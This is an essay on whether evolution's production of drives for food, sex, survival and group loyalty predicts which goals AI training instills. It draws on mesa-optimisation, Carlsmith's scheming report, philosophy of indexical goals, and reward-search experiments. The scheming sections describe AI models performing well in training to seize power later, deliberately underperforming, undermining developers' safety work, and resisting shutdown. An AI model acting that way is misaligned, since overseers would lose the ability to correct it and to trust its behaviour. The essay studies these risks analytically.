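# Evolution's self-directed drives as an analogy for the goals AI training produces

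## The question, and how evolution and AI training each work

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence often compare training an AI system to biological evolution. Natural selection shaped animals by favouring whatever spread genes. Yet animals do not try to spread their genes, and only humans know that genes exist. Animals want food, warmth, safety and sex. People want to stay alive and enjoy themselves, and many will also take risks for their family, town or country.

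Like evolution, AI training favours one thing, usually a high score on some task, and it may also produce systems whose aims differ from that score. Which aims they have matters, because an AI system that cares about its own survival, one that is loyal to AI systems as a group and one that cares about some state of the world, such as there being less suffering, would have different reasons to want AI systems to gain power. The human case seems to make the first two aims likely, but whether it does depends on why selection had the results it had and on whether anything in AI training works the same way.

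### Natural selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection requires that individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* uses wolves as its example. If long legs let some wolves catch prey that others narrowly miss, the long-legged wolves leave more young, the young inherit their long legs, and the next generation carries more genes for long legs. Over enough generations, small differences add up to eyes and brains that look designed, although nobody designed them.

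A gene can spread when its carrier has offspring, and also when its carrier helps relatives, because relatives are more likely than chance to carry the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked this out in 1964 and called the resulting measure inclusive fitness. It adds an individual's effect on its own number of offspring to its effect on the offspring of others, weighted by relatedness. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, quote Hamilton's weights as 1 for clones, one half for siblings, one quarter for half-siblings and one eighth for cousins. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* defines relatedness so that a randomly selected member of the population has a weight of zero.

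Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own, and this lets its full sister raise three extra chicks. The bird's inclusive fitness changes by −1 + ½ × 3 = +½, so selection favours helping. If the sister raised only one extra chick, the change would be −½, and selection would work against helping.

Hamilton's definition also excludes help that an individual receives because its own neighbours are unusually helpful. That help counts towards the helpers' inclusive fitness instead. Wild and West explain that counting it for both would count the same offspring twice, and the theory would then predict too much cooperation. Biologists still disagree about this exclusion. Fromhage and colleagues argue that it removes too much, and they propose a rival measure, "folk inclusive fitness", which restores the received help and harm. Wild and West reply that their opponents have misread Hamilton, who kept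 the social effects that everyone in the population experiences on average.

The comparison with AI depends little on how this dispute is resolved, because the dispute is over which quantity organisms appear designed to maximise. Wild and West call the principle an approximation, and they italicise "as if" when they say that selection leads organisms to look *as if* someone had designed them to maximise fitness. A bird can behave in a way that raises its inclusive fitness while caring only about the open beaks in front of it.

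### How developers train a model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training changes the weights, and every copy of the finished model has the same ones.

The first stage is pretraining. The network predicts the next word in passage after passage from an enormous body of text, a formula called the cost function measures how wrong each prediction was, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of university lecture notes, writes the adjustment as

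Δθ = −ε ∂J/∂θ

where θ stands for the weights, J for the cost and ε for a small step size. The derivative ∂J/∂θ gives the slope: how fast the cost would rise if a weight went up slightly. The minus sign moves each weight in the opposite direction, and the weights with the most influence on the cost move furthest. After a vast number of such steps the network predicts text well, and to do that it has to pick up a good deal about the things people write about.

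To turn a network that continues text into an assistant that answers questions or carries out tasks, developers add reinforcement learning. The model acts and receives a number called a reward, and gradient descent makes the actions that received high reward more likely. The reward may come from people's ratings of the model's answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from an automatic check, such as testing whether a program runs.

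Reinforcement learning proceeds in episodes, stretches of activity that each receive their own reward. A chess game or a conversation with a user is a natural episode. But Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Scheming AIs* that what developers call an episode may differ from the span of time over which training pressures the model to care about results. He counts a consequence as inside that span only if it can affect the gradients. For example, training that ends on 1 July cannot reward a model for anything that happens in August.

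The details of the training algorithm can affect whether an agent learns to give up reward in its own episode for reward in a later one. Suppose each day is an episode, and an agent can either collect 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the agent that acts the next day. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues that Carlsmith describes, a simple policy-gradient method, which directly strengthens rewarded actions, taught agents to take the point. Under some settings, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, taught them to pass the reward on most of the time.

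Even when the period over which a model is rewarded is clear, its goals may extend beyond that period. A model rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes might learn the goal of getting coins in those ten minutes or for all time. Both goals can earn the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one the model learns. Carlsmith gives a human example. Some people try to influence what the world will be like in a trillion years, although evolution has run for only a few billion and cannot have selected anyone for effects that far ahead.

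### Evolution as an optimiser that produced another

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes this gap between the reward and the learned aim as a general problem. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of the weights. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

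If gradient descent arrives at weights that make the network itself search through plans, there are two optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". Each has an objective, but the programmers write down only the base optimiser's. The mesa-optimiser's is whatever objective happened to produce good scores during training.

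Evolution is their example from outside computing. To a first approximation, it selects organisms for inclusive fitness, which makes it the base optimiser. Most of its products, such as plants, merely carry out heuristics that selection has already tested. Human brains make plans, and those plans serve aims other than spreading the planner's genes. Planning also produces behaviour that is quite new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers, and here human aims can diverge widely from inclusive fitness. A couple who decide against having children, for example, may do very well by their own standards despite having very low inclusive fitness.

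In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call this illustration an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but warn that it will not stand up to intense scrutiny. They also wanted to replace the older term "optimization daemons" because it came out of discussions of humans and evolution and had anthropomorphic overtones. Their basic point doesn't depend on biology. For example, an agent learning to find the door in mazes where every door is red earns exactly the same reward whether it aims for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may go for either a door or a red object.

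This existence proof is useful, but it shows only that a mind can end up with a different objective from the one it was selected for. It doesn't show how often that happens or what the other objective will be. In the maze, the unintended objective is redness, which has nothing to do with the agent's own survival or with other agents like it. If humans ended up with self-preservation and group loyalty, those drives had their own causes, which the statement that "evolution produced minds with other aims" leaves out.

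The example has nevertheless become ordinary teaching material. Hanada wrote his notes for third- and fourth-year students and claims no originality for them, so they are a fair guide to what is now treated as common knowledge. He presents humans as the "famous example" of a learned objective that differs from the training objective. Evolution optimised people for leaving offspring, while people pursue pleasure, love and curiosity. These aims agreed with leaving offspring in the environment where humans evolved, but they no longer do. People use contraception, and a taste for sweet food that once led them to scarce nutrition now makes them overweight. Hanada leaves out the footnote's caution, but even in his version selection produced more than one kind of goal. People want pleasure for themselves, while love is largely for somebody else and curiosity is directed at the world.

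### Why the kind of goal matters

Carlsmith asks whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs, which he calls scheming. In 2023 he estimated a probability of about 25 per cent that a system would scheme if it was somewhat better than human, pursued goals coherently, understood its own situation, and was trained with pretraining and then RLHF on varied, long, real-world tasks. His estimate assumes that the system's goals are definite enough to predict its behaviour in new circumstances. He accepts this assumption for the sake of argument, but says confusion about it is one of the most likely ways the whole debate could be going wrong.

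The most common argument for expecting scheming does not depend on the model having any particular goal. Power helps with most ambitious long-term aims, and a model that behaves well in training may keep its aims intact until it has a chance to act on them. It can do this because gradient descent hardly changes the weights when the model's outputs already score well, since the slope is then small. Hanada explains the idea to his students this way, but adds that it is an idealisation to say the weights do not change at all.

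So this argument requires the model's goal to survive further training. Suppose a model wants paperclips, but further training will make it want staples instead. Its paperclip goal gives it no reason to help its later self gain power. Carlsmith then considers two other goals that would give it a reason. A model might value its own survival whatever goals it ends up with, and so work for the later staple-maker because it would still be the same model. This is an indexical goal, meaning one that can be stated only by pointing to its holder. Or a model might be loyal to AIs as a group and want them in power simply because they are AIs.

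A model that wants there to be less suffering has reason to help a second AI only if it expects that AI to reduce suffering or to do something in return. It might well expect that. Carlsmith thinks AIs from similar training will plausibly have similar values, and he worries about this possibility more than about loyalty or self-concern. But the model's reason to help depends on what the second AI would do with power, so evidence that it would do something else would remove that reason. Such evidence would make no difference to a model that was loyal to AIs as such.

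These kinds of goal would also lead to different behaviour. A model protecting its goal has to keep its reward high, since low reward would lead training to correct it. A model that cares only that some AI takes power can do badly on purpose, or undermine its developers' safety work early, and accept that training will then change it. Carlsmith imagines such a model faking a misleading form of misalignment and giving up its chance of deployment if that helps an AI take power.

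Carlsmith doubts both of these special goals, with good reason. The argument for scheming relied on the large number of goals that would lead to it. Loyalty to AIs as such is one very specific goal, so anyone who predicts it must explain why training would produce that one. Carlsmith offers two parallels from human life. People form tribes and alliances based on very broad similarities, sometimes without knowing much about what the tribe stands for. People also work on behalf of their future selves while knowing that their goals will change somewhat, partly because they care about personal identity for its own sake. The second parallel gives the hypothesis less support than it needs, as Carlsmith half concedes, because people do not extend this concern to every possible future self, such as one who has become a murderer.

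He adds a possible route to each goal that depends less on human psychology. AIs might converge on a moral outlook in which the liberation of AIs is good in itself. If a model has to keep pursuing an objective while training alters its weights mid-episode, it may learn to cooperate with later versions of itself. That habit might extend to versions with different goals, but it would then have to extend beyond the episode, where training exerts no direct pressure.

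Carlsmith does not think these speculations give much support to either hypothesis. He warns that drawing strong conclusions from the human case runs a serious risk of anthropomorphism, at least unless we can explain why the causes behind the human facts would also apply to AIs. He allows that the burden of proof may shift if gradient descent pushes a model toward whatever goal will make it scheme, because scheming earns reward. (Elsewhere in the report, he explores a version of this idea by imagining that selection on humans continues for vastly longer.) But in that case, training could also produce other strange goals, some of which have nothing to do with AI power. His example is an AI that games its training so that its designers will get raises.

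His condition seems right, but it is hard to meet. People have bodies that can die and relatives who share their genes, and selection acted on both facts. The human parallels are informative about AI only if something in training has a comparable effect.

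## Goals about oneself, one's group and the world

An animal or an AI system that "cares about itself" might want to survive, to feel pleasure or to be the one who succeeds. Or it might protect itself only so that it can finish a job. These are different goals, and a process that produces one won't necessarily produce the others. The most useful tool for distinguishing them comes from two 1979 philosophy papers, both mainly about belief.

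### Why a description cannot replace "I"

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He pushed his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and the trail grew thicker with each lap. When he realised that he was that shopper, he stopped and straightened the sack in his cart.

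He would have expressed his new belief as "I am making a mess". "I" is an indexical, a word like "here" or "now" whose reference depends on who says it, where and when. Perry argues that no name or description can replace it in explaining why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believes "I am John Perry", which brings the indexical back. "The only bearded philosopher in the store is making a mess" fails for the same reason. Perry also imagines mirrors at the ends of the aisle, in which he sees his own reflection and takes it for another shopper. He correctly believes that the man he sees is making a mess, but this belief would only make him walk faster.

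The word "now" can be just as hard to replace. A professor knows all morning that his department meets at noon, but he stays in his office until he comes to believe that the meeting starts now.

Perry concludes that the state a person is in differs from what the person believes by being in it. All the shoppers who would say "I am making a mess" are in the same state, and each will look in their own cart, but each has a belief about a different person. Goals work the same way. Two hungry people are in the same kind of state, but each wants a different body fed, so their similarity leads them to compete if there is only one sandwich. Philosophers still argue about how special these cases are. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintains that there are some essential indexicals, at least in the sense he originally meant.

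### Worlds and positions within them

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, extends the point to desire. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Even if both gods think their world is very good and want no other, one of them could still want to be the god on the tallest mountain. This isn't a wish for a different world, because the same world contains both gods whichever one he is.

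Lewis therefore treats a desire as aimed at a property the person wants to have, such as being healthy. Wanting the world to be a certain way then means wanting to live in a world like that. He compares a saintly crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, with a snob who would like to live in a better part of town. Both want to live somewhere, but the crusader's wish is about the whole world and the snob's is about his own place in it.

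An impersonal goal assigns a value u(w) to each possible world w. An indexical goal assigns a value u(w, i) to a world w and the inhabitant i that the agent is in that world. The impersonal goal is the special case in which u(w, i) = u(w, j) for any two inhabitants i and j of the same world. A goal is therefore indexical if the value it assigns can change with which inhabitant the agent is, while every fact about the world stays the same.

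One of Lewis's examples shows why choices sometimes require the second form. Rudolf Lingens, a character he borrows from Perry, has lost his memory and is wandering in a library. He knows that he is in either the Stanford library, where the way out is downstairs, or the Widener library, where it is upstairs, and that each building contains a lost amnesiac. A world where both men go down is good for the man at Stanford and bad for the man at Widener, so Lingens cannot say how much he likes it until he knows which man he is. A value for the world alone is therefore not enough for him to choose.

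Lewis notes that decision theory barely changes as a result. Agents still weigh values by probabilities, but they attach both to positions in worlds rather than to worlds alone. A position may include a time as well as a person. Lewis looks forward to sitting by the fire and thinking "Thank goodness that's over" about his graduate admissions work. He knew all along which day the work would end, so what he is glad about by the fire is that he is now past it.

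### How an agent could have a selfish goal

The formula u(w, i) describes an indexical goal but doesn't explain how a brain or a program could contain one. Wei Dai's LessWrong forum post *Where do selfish values come from?* lists three possible designs for a selfish agent.

A perception-based agent values only what reaches its own inputs. Dai's example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that tries to maximise the reward it receives. If such an agent values pleasure, it pursues its own, because no one else's pleasure reaches its inputs.

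A self-describing agent has a fixed goal about the world that includes a detailed description of one individual, the agent itself. Its designer might write the goal as "let the person with these fingerprints and this history do well". This goal is not indexical by the test above, because any other agent that held it would look after the same person.

A narrowing agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. If it sees a red door, for example, it no longer cares about people who saw a blue one. After a short period of ordinary life, it cares about hardly anyone but itself.

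Dai rules out the self-describing design for newborns because nobody is born with a detailed self-description in their brain. Identical twins start life with the same genes, so the genes cannot describe one twin and leave out the other, yet each twin feels his own hunger and wants food for himself. Dai suggests that people are perception-based or narrowing agents, or that they once were and have since turned themselves into self-describing ones.

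One commenter in the discussion replies that the brain needs no description because it can use a pointer, much like a number stored in a computer that gives the location of some data. The number leads to different data if it is copied to a computer with different files, but to the same data if the whole computer is moved. Similarly, a goal such as "keep this body fed" can be worded identically in every brain but refer to a different body in each, because each brain sits in its own body.

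This reply seems right about animals, and Perry's argument supports it. An agent that identifies itself by a description can know everything about the person it is supposed to protect and still not know that it is that person. *On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023) discusses a soldier who performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory to an injury. He would still get hungry and eat, whereas if his self-concern consisted of a description of his past, he would no longer know whom to look after.

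Another commenter gave a still simpler explanation, that people naturally tend to care about their own pleasures and pains because those are the only ones they can feel. Dai replied that this is just the perception-based design, which creates a problem when the agent thinks ahead.

### The copy test

The discussion under *Where do selfish values come from?* uses a thought experiment to illustrate the problem. Suppose a machine is about to copy a person. Afterwards, one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy.

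Before the copying, an egoist does not know which copy it will be. If it gives each an equal chance, its expected pleasure is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ if the chooser takes 1 unit for itself, and ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 if the chooser gives the other copy 2 units. So it wants the chooser to be generous, and this holds as long as its probability of becoming the chooser is below two thirds. After the copying, the chooser knows which copy it is, and it takes the 1 unit because it would otherwise get nothing.

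| Type of agent | What it wants the chooser to do, before copying | What it does as the chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Perception-based egoist | Give 2 to the other copy | Takes 1 for itself |
| Narrowing agent | Give 2 to the other copy | Takes 1 for itself |
| Self-describing agent whose description fits both copies | Give 2 to the other copy | Gives 2 to the other copy |
| Agent that wants as much pleasure in the world as possible | Give 2 to the other copy | Gives 2 to the other copy |

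The narrowing agent changes its mind because only one copy observes that it has the choice, and that copy then stops caring about the other. If a self-describing agent's description fits only one of the copies, both will favour that copy, whichever is choosing. The chooser may then take the 1 unit, but the agent will have wanted this all along.

An egoist that expects to be copied therefore has a reason to commit its copies to being generous. It could arrange a penalty for keeping the 1 unit, or rewrite its own goals so that each copy will value the other's pleasure. Either would raise its expected pleasure from ½ to 1. It has to act before it is copied, because the copy that makes the choice will gain nothing by being generous.

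The conflict arises because the pointer "my" refers to whoever holds the goal. A perfect copy of an egoist also has the goal "my pleasure", but it wants its own pleasure rather than the original's, so the two are rivals. If their goal were impersonal, both would want the same outcome and would be allies.

Dai first made the objection with a stranger case, the counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for some money, and on heads it pays a much larger sum, but only to an agent that would have paid on tails. Before the toss, an agent does best by being the kind that pays. Once it sees tails, a perception-based or narrowing agent refuses, because it no longer gives any weight to the worlds where the coin landed heads. A commenter objected that the mugging has no clear right answer, and the copying case was a response to this. It is the better example,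 because both copies actually exist and the egoist's choice leaves someone it might have become worse off.

Dai expects that a narrowing AI would freeze its present values and become a self-describing agent, which would keep it selfish. A person might instead decide that the narrowing had been a mistake and undo it, and undoing all of it would return them to caring about everyone. Dai says he doesn't know what to conclude, and the argument leaves both possibilities open. The argument also applies only to an agent that can foresee copying and change its own goals, a situation animals have never faced. Developers routinely copy AI models, although what "I" would refer to in a model is much less clear than it is for a creature with one body.

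The copy test cannot detect every indexical goal. An agent loyal to its own copies would also give away the 2 units, before and after. A choice between 2 units for the other copy and 3 for a stranger could distinguish this agent from one with an impersonal goal.

### Selfishness, reasons and survival

A goal can be indexical without being selfish. One commenter asked Dai about an agent that travels in the backpack of the person it cares about. If the agent's goal is "protect whoever is carrying me", the goal refers to the agent, but the person carrying the agent benefits.

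A desire is selfish only if it aims at some benefit for the person who has it. Someone's desire that strangers suffer less is his own, but it need not be selfish. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, considers the thought that people prefer satisfying their own desires and interests to satisfying anyone else's. Even if they do, it doesn't follow that everyone is selfish.

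Philosophers draw a related distinction between reasons, which Thomas Nagel described in 1970 using the words "subjective" and "objective". Derek Parfit introduced the terms "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral" in 1984, and Nagel adopted them two years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. Nagel's original definition uses principles of the form "for every person p, if an act has feature R, then p has a reason to promote it". The reason is agent-relative if the description of R must mention p. *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Distinction* contrasts an egoist's reason to eat healthily, which is that he will benefit, with a utilitarian's reason to give to charity, which is that total well-being will rise.

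This resembles the difference between u(w, i) and u(w), but it concerns reasons, or what people ought to do. An agent can have an indexical goal whether or not any principle supports it, as a hungry dog does. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2009), in *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, adds that philosophers disagree about what the terms apply to. Nagel uses them for values, reasons and principles, and Parfit for whole moral theories and the aims these give people.

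Self-preservation can be a final goal, wanted for its own sake, or an instrumental goal, wanted as a means to something else. A wartime surgeon might stay out of range of the guns because the wounded need her. If an equally good surgeon could replace her at once, she would lose this reason for staying safe, but a surgeon who wanted to live for its own sake would still take cover. As long as no replacement is available, the two behave the same way.

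Survival as a final goal also differs from survival as a means when training is about to change the agent's other goals. A paperclip-maker that will come to want staples has a reason to protect its later self only if survival is one of its final goals. But resisting shutdown does not show that an AI system has an indexical goal, one about itself, since it may be protecting its work.

### My country and my creed

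Group loyalty usually refers to its holder too, but indirectly, through "the group that I belong to". In a LessWrong comment, Carl Shulman raised the possibility that concern for one's in-group, because it is indexical, gives different groups different values. A Swedish patriot and a Norwegian patriot may both feel and say "my country first" but want opposite results from a war between their countries.

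People can favour Norway without having this kind of goal. A foreigner may want Norway to do well because she admires its laws, and another foreigner can share her goal completely. One test is to imagine a Norwegian patriot learning that he belongs to the other nation. His loyalty would move to that nation if it was to "my country", and stay where it was if it was to Norway itself. Most patriotism probably contains some of each.

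Devotion to a doctrine need not be indexical. The goal "let everyone follow these teachings" means the same thing whoever holds it. People usually get their doctrines from their families, but how someone acquired a goal is separate from what the goal is about. A believer may still care more about "my church" than about what it teaches, which would become clear if the church abandoned the teachings and he had to choose between them.

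By the same test, a model's loyalty to AIs as its own kind is like a patriot's loyalty to their country, regardless of how selection came to favour such loyalty in people. A belief that AIs deserve freedom is impersonal, and a human could share it.

### Some harder cases

Hunger is indexical and directed at the holder's own body, but it isn't a desire to survive. A person with a fever may have no appetite when he badly needs food, and someone who has just eaten enough may still want dessert. It is less clear whether hunger aims at a fed body or only at the end of an unpleasant feeling. Lewis reports that the philosopher W. V. Quine preferred to treat some primitive attitudes as directed at patterns of stimulation. On that view, a pill that removed the feeling would satisfy hunger as well as a meal would. Other goals clearly aim at more than the holder's own experience. A commenter under Dai's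 post says that he could care about the number of ducks in a pond he cannot see. If he cared only about believing that there were many ducks, a drug that produced the belief would be enough.

Parental love is indexical in most cases but not selfish. PhilPapers' *Agent-Relative Value* gives a daughter's happiness, alongside the agent's own, as an example of an agent-relative reason. When a school is on fire, each parent looks for their own child. But the outcome a parent wants does not have to include the parent. In the biblical story of Solomon's judgement, the true mother would rather have another woman raise her son than see him die. A mother who found out that the hospital had switched her baby with another might well go on loving the child she had raised. By then her love is for that particular child, and she could want him to flourish even in a world where she had never met him.

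Martyrdom shows that a person wanted something more than to stay alive, but not what that was. A martyr may have died for a doctrine, which is an impersonal goal, or for his own people, which is a group-directed one. If he expected to enjoy a reward in paradise, his motive may even have been selfish.

Wanting to be the one who cures a disease mixes the two forms, and the mixture can be written down. Suppose a researcher loses one unit of value for each year T that passes before the cure and gains b units if she is the one who finds it:

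u(w, i) = −T + b if i finds the cure, and −T if someone else does.

If b is 0, her goal is impersonal, and she would give her notes to a rival to bring the cure forward by even one day. If b is 2, she would keep them unless sharing them would bring the cure forward by more than two years.

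## Why evolution built desires for food and sex instead of a desire for fitness

There are two correct explanations for why a dog eats. The proximate cause, as biologists call it, is what moves the animal: its stomach is empty and it smells meat. The ultimate cause is why the drive exists. The dog's ancestors with good appetites lived longer and left more pups, so the genes behind the appetite spread.

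People often confuse why a desire evolved with what they want when they talk about themselves. "Parents love their children in order to spread their genes" explains only why people who loved their children became common, though it sounds like a claim about what parents secretly want. A father who sits up all night with a feverish child wants the child to get well, and he may never have heard of genes.

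In the late 1980s the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby built a theory of the mind on this distinction. Biologists had often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximise inclusive fitness, which is useful for predicting how they forage or choose mates. Cosmides and Tooby argued that brains contain many separate adaptations rather than this general aim. Each adaptation responds to something that went along with fitness in the past, such as food, mates or offspring. An animal acts on these adaptations whether or not doing so spreads its genes today. A reed warbler, for example, will feed the cuckoo chick in its nest even after the chick has pushed out the warbler's own eggs.

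A bird that wanted to spread its genes, and knew how, would throw a cuckoo chick out of its nest. So it isn't obvious why selection favoured separate drives over a single desire for fitness.

### What an animal would have to know

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) show in *Information, evolution and utility* that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world does best if it values only its expected number of descendants. If it also enjoyed eating for its own sake, it would sometimes eat when doing so reduced that number. A taste for food can therefore help only an agent that makes mistakes about what leads to descendants.

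Real animals make many such mistakes because the facts they would need are so complicated. To choose a meal by its effect on descendants, an animal would have to know what vitamin A does in the body and how that affects its chance of having healthy young. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that even a rudimentary summary of nutrition would run to thousands of pages. It is much easier for mutation to make an animal like carrots slightly more. If animals that like carrots leave more young, the liking spreads, however complicated the reasons carrots help.

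An animal also has too few descendants to learn from them what increases its fitness, an argument Samuelson and Swinkels credit to the economist Arthur Robson (2001). An animal that tried to work out which foods lead to more offspring would have only a few births to learn from, each long after the meals in question. A full stomach follows a meal within minutes, and signals this quick mostly come from the animal's own body.

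Samuelson and Swinkels put the argument into a small model. An animal finds some food and can eat it or leave it. Eating leads to success, which here means surviving long enough to reproduce, with probability p. Leaving the food leads to success with probability q. The animal doesn't know these probabilities, so it acts on estimates of them, p̂ and q̂. It gets 1 unit of utility from success and y units from the act of eating, so y measures how strong its taste for the food is. It eats whenever

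y + p̂ > q̂

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal judges it perfectly. Leaving the food always gives a one-third chance of success, but the animal doesn't know this, and its estimate q̂ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Such an animal might be able to see how dangerous the food is to reach but not how dangerous it is to go hungry.

Suppose that the animal's chance of success if it eats, p, is 0.4, and it guesses that its chance if it leaves the food, q, is 0.6. Without a taste for the food, it leaves, and its actual chance of success is one third, lower than if it had eaten. With a taste of strength y = 1/3, it adds 1/3 to p, compares 0.73 with 0.6, and eats. The taste can also cause mistakes. If p is 0.2 and the guess is 0.4, an animal with the taste eats and has only a 0.2 chance of success, when leaving would have given it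 one third. But the taste prevents more harm than it causes, and Samuelson and Swinkels calculate that its best strength is 1/3.

The average success rates follow from these numbers. Without the taste, the animal eats with probability p, because that is how often a random guess falls below p. Its average chance of success is

∫₀¹ [p × p + ⅓ × (1 − p)] dp = ½

With the taste, the average rises to 0.525. An animal that knew both probabilities would average 0.556, so the taste recovers almost half of what the animal loses by not knowing them.

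Now suppose the environment changes. Food becomes plentiful, and an animal that leaves a meal has a two-thirds chance of success.

| Type of animal | Average success when leaving food gives 1/3 | Average success when leaving food gives 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on its own estimates | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Has a taste for the food (y = 1/3) | 0.525 | 0.599 |
| Knows both probabilities | 0.556 | 0.722 |

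The taste that used to help the animals is now a handicap. Selection would now favour an equally strong distaste, which would raise average success to 0.691, but this change would take generations, and in the meantime the animals go on enjoying the food. The psychologist Henry Plotkin calls this difficulty the "uncertain futures problem", according to *The Things We Do*, a book about behaviour. Selection fits animals to the conditions their ancestors lived in, and when conditions change too much, the species may die out, as most species have.

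The model also predicts how strong each drive should be. The best y satisfies

E[p − q | p̂ − q̂ = −y] = 0

When an animal's taste for food leaves it exactly undecided, eating and leaving should on average be equally good for its fitness. So a drive's strength depends on how badly the animal misjudges close decisions, which may have little to do with how important the activity is. Courtship matters a great deal for reproduction, but an animal that likes sex and knows what leads to it needs no separate taste for courtship. The urge to blink is very hard to resist because people almost never have reliable information that they should stop.

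Samuelson and Swinkels use the same reasoning to explain temptation. A hunter may know a good deal about the dangers of today's hunt but very little about whether a famine is coming. He therefore does better to trust his own judgement about whether to hunt than about whether to eat a steak already in front of him. A craving that grows stronger when food is within reach reduces the influence of his judgement in the second case. It also explains why people who easily leave cashews in the pantry struggle to resist them on the coffee table.

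This argument doesn't explain why most animals have no desire for fitness at all. The animal in the model still gets utility from success, and Samuelson and Swinkels note that it would do worse without that utility. Their result is that selection favours adding a taste for food to a desire for fitness. The most likely explanation for why most animals lack that desire is that a brain can't want something it can't represent, and a frog has no concept of a descendant. Even people, who can think about descendants, had no concept of a gene until very recently.

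### Searching for the best reward

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), the computer scientists Singh, Lewis and Barto studied a similar question by experiment. They looked for the internal rewards that would make a learning agent fittest. The agents learned from their rewards using Q-learning, while the researchers scored fitness separately, so reward and fitness could differ.

In the first experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every time step on which it wasn't hungry, and hunger returned one step after each meal. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The food and water stayed in place throughout an agent's life, but their corners varied between worlds.

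Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. They let the agents live for 75,000 steps. The reward function that led to the highest fitness was this one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent with this reward function receives 0.04 less reward when it is also thirsty. The fitness score does not include thirst, yet every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included some penalty for it. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some reward functions made it so rewarding not to be thirsty that the agents drank far more and ate too little.

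The penalty helps because an agent rewarded only for eating has to discover that walking away from the food, towards the water, leads to reward many steps later. Q-learning would discover this with unlimited experience, but the agent has only one life. The penalty for thirst gives it a reason to look for water from the start, though it still has to learn where the water is. Singh and colleagues conclude that the best rewards reflect what is the same in every world and leave the agent to learn what varies.

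Their second experiment produced something like curiosity. The grid contained two boxes, and an agent could eat only by opening a closed box and taking the food on the very next step, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life, so it could gain no fitness in the first half. The best of 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box less unpleasant for a hungry agent than a closed one. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and they already knew how to get the food when it appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward began learning this only once the food appeared.

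These results support the information argument, but they have the same limit. In both experiments, the best reward functions gave their highest values to not being hungry, which was what counted as fitness in these small worlds. The rewards tied to thirst and curiosity supplemented a reward for fitness rather than replacing it.

In these experiments, Singh and colleagues tested every reward function on a list rather than evolving them. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) used a search that imitates evolution, and also found rewards that taught agents better than the obvious reward for the task. *Strong Mitigation*, a later paper by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, found that an agent with limited computing power can do better by its designer's standard when it pursues a goal other than that standard. So proxies can have an advantage without biology, but only when the agent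 is limited in some way.

An earlier experiment came closer to natural selection. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn if survival and reproduction were the only feedback. As Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) explain in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, each agent inherited the starting weights of two neural networks. An action network selected the agent's actions, and an evaluation network rated how well the agent was doing. The evaluation network stayed fixed for the agent's lifetime and trained the action network, so part of what evolved was a set of likes and dislikes.

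In Ackley and Littman's simulation, populations with both evolution and learning were more likely to last to the end than populations with only one of them. This is good evidence that selection can produce useful internal rewards without a programmer to write them, but it doesn't show how closely those rewards matched fitness.

Evolved desires may never match fitness for long. Abrantes and colleagues point out that when many agents evolve together, each one's fitness depends on how the others behave. As the others change, so does the reward that would serve an agent best, and evolution has no fixed end point. The researchers avoided this problem by rewarding their simulated agents directly for the survival and reproduction of their genes, including copies that their relatives carried. In two simple environments, these agents became better at surviving and reproducing than agents from a leading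 evolutionary algorithm.

A reward for fitness can work, but something outside the agent has to supply it. Abrantes and colleagues' program tracked which agents carried which genes and assigned rewards on that basis. Animals have no access to that information, but AI developers, who also reward their models from outside, can often measure what they want.

### Whether evolution optimised for fitness at all

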